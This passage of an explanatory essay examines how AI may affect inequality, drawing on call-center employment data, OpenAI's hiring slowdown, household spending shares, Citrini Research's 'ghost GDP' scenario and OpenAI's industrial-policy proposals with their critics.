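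If that is right, AI is already widening the gap between low and high earners. But it conflicts with the American and Danish payroll studies, which both found that companies adjusted hiring rather than pay. Those studies have better data, since they use monthly records of what employers paid instead of comparing whole occupations.

### Call centers and OpenAI's own hiring

Customer service is one of the clearest tests, because chatbots can do much of it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call centers worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their December 2023 peak. Employment has been lower than a year earlier in each of the past eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since the firm's records began in 2009. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots,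 though this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

Among call center workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs, only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Revelio Labs cites International Labour Organization research showing that in poorer countries, the office jobs most exposed to automation have given women and young people a way into stable work. Automating customer support might therefore save customers in rich countries a little money while making it harder for a young woman in Manila to get her first office job.

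So far, the Philippines has done better than that. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may make labor easier to trade between countries by removing language barriers. If so, some companies may be moving work to the Philippines while others replace it with software.

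OpenAI's plans fit the evidence on hiring. At the January town hall, Altman said the company would "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do much more with fewer people. Gairola (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*, reports that Altman ruled out a hiring freeze. Altman said he wanted to avoid hiring aggressively and then finding that AI could do the work. Tangermann connected the slowdown to OpenAI's heavy losses, which may also have played a part.

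Slower hiring spares current employees but hurts people who haven't started their careers. It may also work against Altman's hope of helping people without connections, because knowing someone at a company probably matters more when it hires two beginners instead of ten.

### Whose spending would AI make cheaper?

In 2025, the poorest fifth of American households spent an average of $37,935 and the richest fifth $159,512, or 4.2 times as much, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their incomes before tax were much further apart, at $18,125 and $286,188. Many households in the poorest fifth can spend more than they earn because they are retirees drawing on savings or students who borrow.

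The average household spent 33.9 percent of its money on housing and 13 percent on food. *Americans now spend nearly half of their budgets on food and housing* (Hong, 2026) reports that this was the largest combined share in 15 years. Poorer households depend on these basics more. The richest fifth spends about three times as much on housing as the poorest fifth, according to the Bureau's 2024 figures, reported in Traders Union's *U.S. household spending gap highlights pressure on lower-income consumers*. The richest fifth's total spending is 4.2 times as high, so housing's share of the budget is roughly 1.4 times as large for the poorest fifth as for the richest.

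AI can't quickly make homes cheaper, and housing takes up a larger share of poor households' budgets. Suppose a poor household spends 42 percent of its budget on housing and a rich one spends 30 percent. If AI lowers all other prices by 10 percent and housing costs don't change, the poor household's bills fall by 5.8 percent and the rich household's by 7 percent, which slightly widens the gap between them.

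Prices of the other goods and services won't all fall equally either. Rich households buy more of the legal advice, accounting and private tutoring that AI can already help with. Poor households would gain more from robots that cut the cost of food and basic goods, but those savings are further off. For now, the memory shortage is raising the minimum price of a phone by driving the cheapest models off the market.

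The best argument for an equalizing effect is that AI could give poor households services they now go without. A tenant who gets an eviction notice and can't afford a lawyer can ask a free chatbot what it means and how to reply. The tenant's existing expenses haven't fallen, but the tenant now has help that used to be available mainly to people with money. In April, Altman described uploading blood test results to ChatGPT after asking a doctor, and ChatGPT suggested a supplement and another test in a month. The same answer is worth more to someone who has no doctor, although a mistake is also more dangerous because nobody will catch it.

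### Who uses AI, and who gains most?

People can benefit unequally from AI even when they all have access to a free chatbot. *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* (Monroe, 2025) reports that better-paid workers are more exposed to AI in their jobs, though this depends on how they use it. In Denmark, larger companies and those with more educated staff were more likely to adopt AI. One of the OpenAI speakers in April said that many people try AI once every few months, stay on the default model and don't know that reasoning models exist. People who pay for the best models and practice with them every day may pull further ahead.

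Within a single job, though, AI can help the weakest workers most. Brynjolfsson and two other colleagues studied customer service agents who had an AI assistant and found that their hourly productivity rose by 14 percent on average. The gain was about a third for the least experienced agents and close to zero for the most experienced. The assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations, so it passed some of their skill on to beginners.

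This narrows the gap among people who have the job. But if a beginner with AI can do nearly as much as a veteran, the employer may need fewer people, and the payroll evidence suggests that beginners are the ones who don't get hired.

Broader income figures do not yet show incomes becoming more equal. After inflation, the income of the poorest fifth of American households grew 1.5 percent in 2025, compared with 2.1 percent for all households, according to Equitable Growth (2026). AI probably had little to do with the difference, but any force that narrowed income gaps overall would have to reverse it.

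### Citrini's "ghost GDP"

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a financial newsletter run by James van Geelen, published a thought experiment in which AI makes most people poorer by destroying demand. *Deutsche Bank asked AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the scenario, which is written as a report from 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers stop spending. Other companies lose sales, so they cut costs by adopting more AI and laying off more people. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the American stock market falls 38 percent. Citrini calls the result "ghost GDP" because machines don't shop, and output looks healthy in the national accounts while household incomes collapse.

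Suppose a company lays off five people who earned $80,000 each and spent all of it. It saves $400,000 in wages and pays $50,000 for AI, for a net saving of $350,000. If competition forces it to pass the whole saving on, its customers have $350,000 more to spend elsewhere, and the AI company spends its $50,000 on chips and electricity, so total spending doesn't fall. But if shareholders keep the $350,000 and spend only a quarter of it, total spending drops by $262,500.

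Price cuts would therefore help prevent the collapse Citrini describes. That collapse would happen only if companies kept most of their savings as profit and shareholders left most of that profit unspent. Even with full price cuts, the laid-off workers would suffer, since cheaper goods don't replace an $80,000 salary.

The idea of "ghost GDP" also has a problem. If households stop buying, companies soon stop producing, so GDP falls too unless investment or exports make up the difference. GDP can keep growing while wages shrink, but only if somebody still earns the income and spends it.

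Governments and central banks would also respond by cutting interest rates or, as in 2020, sending people money. Citrini's loop could still do serious damage if layoffs came faster than these responses or politicians couldn't agree on one.

The evidence from 2026 mostly contradicts the scenario's timing. An Anthropic study in March found that AI could in theory handle 94 percent of computer and mathematical tasks and 90 percent of office tasks, but that people were using it for only a fraction of them. The study found no systematic rise in unemployment. Inflation is high, and the Fed has raised interest rates partly because of AI spending, so weak demand is not the current problem. The scenario would look more plausible if investors stopped paying for data centers before displaced employees had found other work.

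### What could governments do?

At the BlackRock summit in March, Altman said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes "if it's hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. Lichtenberg reports that Altman then said, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." Altman also complained that almost every company making layoffs now blames AI, whether or not AI is the reason.

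On 6 April OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", with ideas including public wealth funds and shorter working weeks. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that Altman compared the program to the New Deal.

Altman said at OpenAI's event the same day that if AI does most of today's intellectual work, governments may have to tax that work instead of relying on taxes on people's income. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so falling pay would reduce that revenue just as more people needed help.

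A tax on AI work is hard to design. Suppose the government takes 10 percent of what companies pay for tokens. A company that spends $1,000 owes $100. If token prices fall 11-fold in a year and the company buys the same number, it owes about $9. Higher use might make up the difference, but the government couldn't count on it. A tax on AI companies' profits would avoid that problem, though it would raise little from a company that is still losing money.

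Altman also expects that people will eventually need new ways to own a share of the gains. A public wealth fund would do this by holding investments for everyone, but it would have to be enormous to pay each person much. A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4 percent would give each American about $118 a year.

Altman prefers giving people access to computing power over paying them a monthly stipend, because he thinks they are good at knowing what they need and at using things creatively. Computing power would help someone who wants to start a company, but it wouldn't pay the rent of someone who has just lost a job. Providing it would also suit OpenAI, which sells it. If people received cash instead, they could decide for themselves whether to spend it on computing power.

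Other ideas include more help for people between jobs and benefits that stay with workers when they change employers. Altman said no one should lose health care along with a job. OpenAI also suggested a 32-hour week, which one of the speakers thought should take effect only if AI causes enough disruption. If weekly pay stayed the same, hourly pay would rise by 25 percent. Productivity would take about 11 years to catch up at its most recent growth rate of 2.1 percent a year. Workers would have taken that entire gain as free time, so none of it would lower prices.

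Critics mostly objected to who was making the proposals and how vague they were. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought the paper was worth taking seriously as a way of setting an agenda. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, said that officials had heard nearly all of it in 2023 and 2024, and that a way to carry it out was missing.

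Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found the paper more concrete than OpenAI's earlier ones. But he said Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor has been OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was attacking politicians who push policies that OpenAI now endorses. The group has opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was harsher. He argued that such large changes would not happen without a hard political fight, so the paper might serve as "cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the AI industry to put its political money and lobbying skills behind the agenda, but the paper's vagueness and timing made him doubt that it would.
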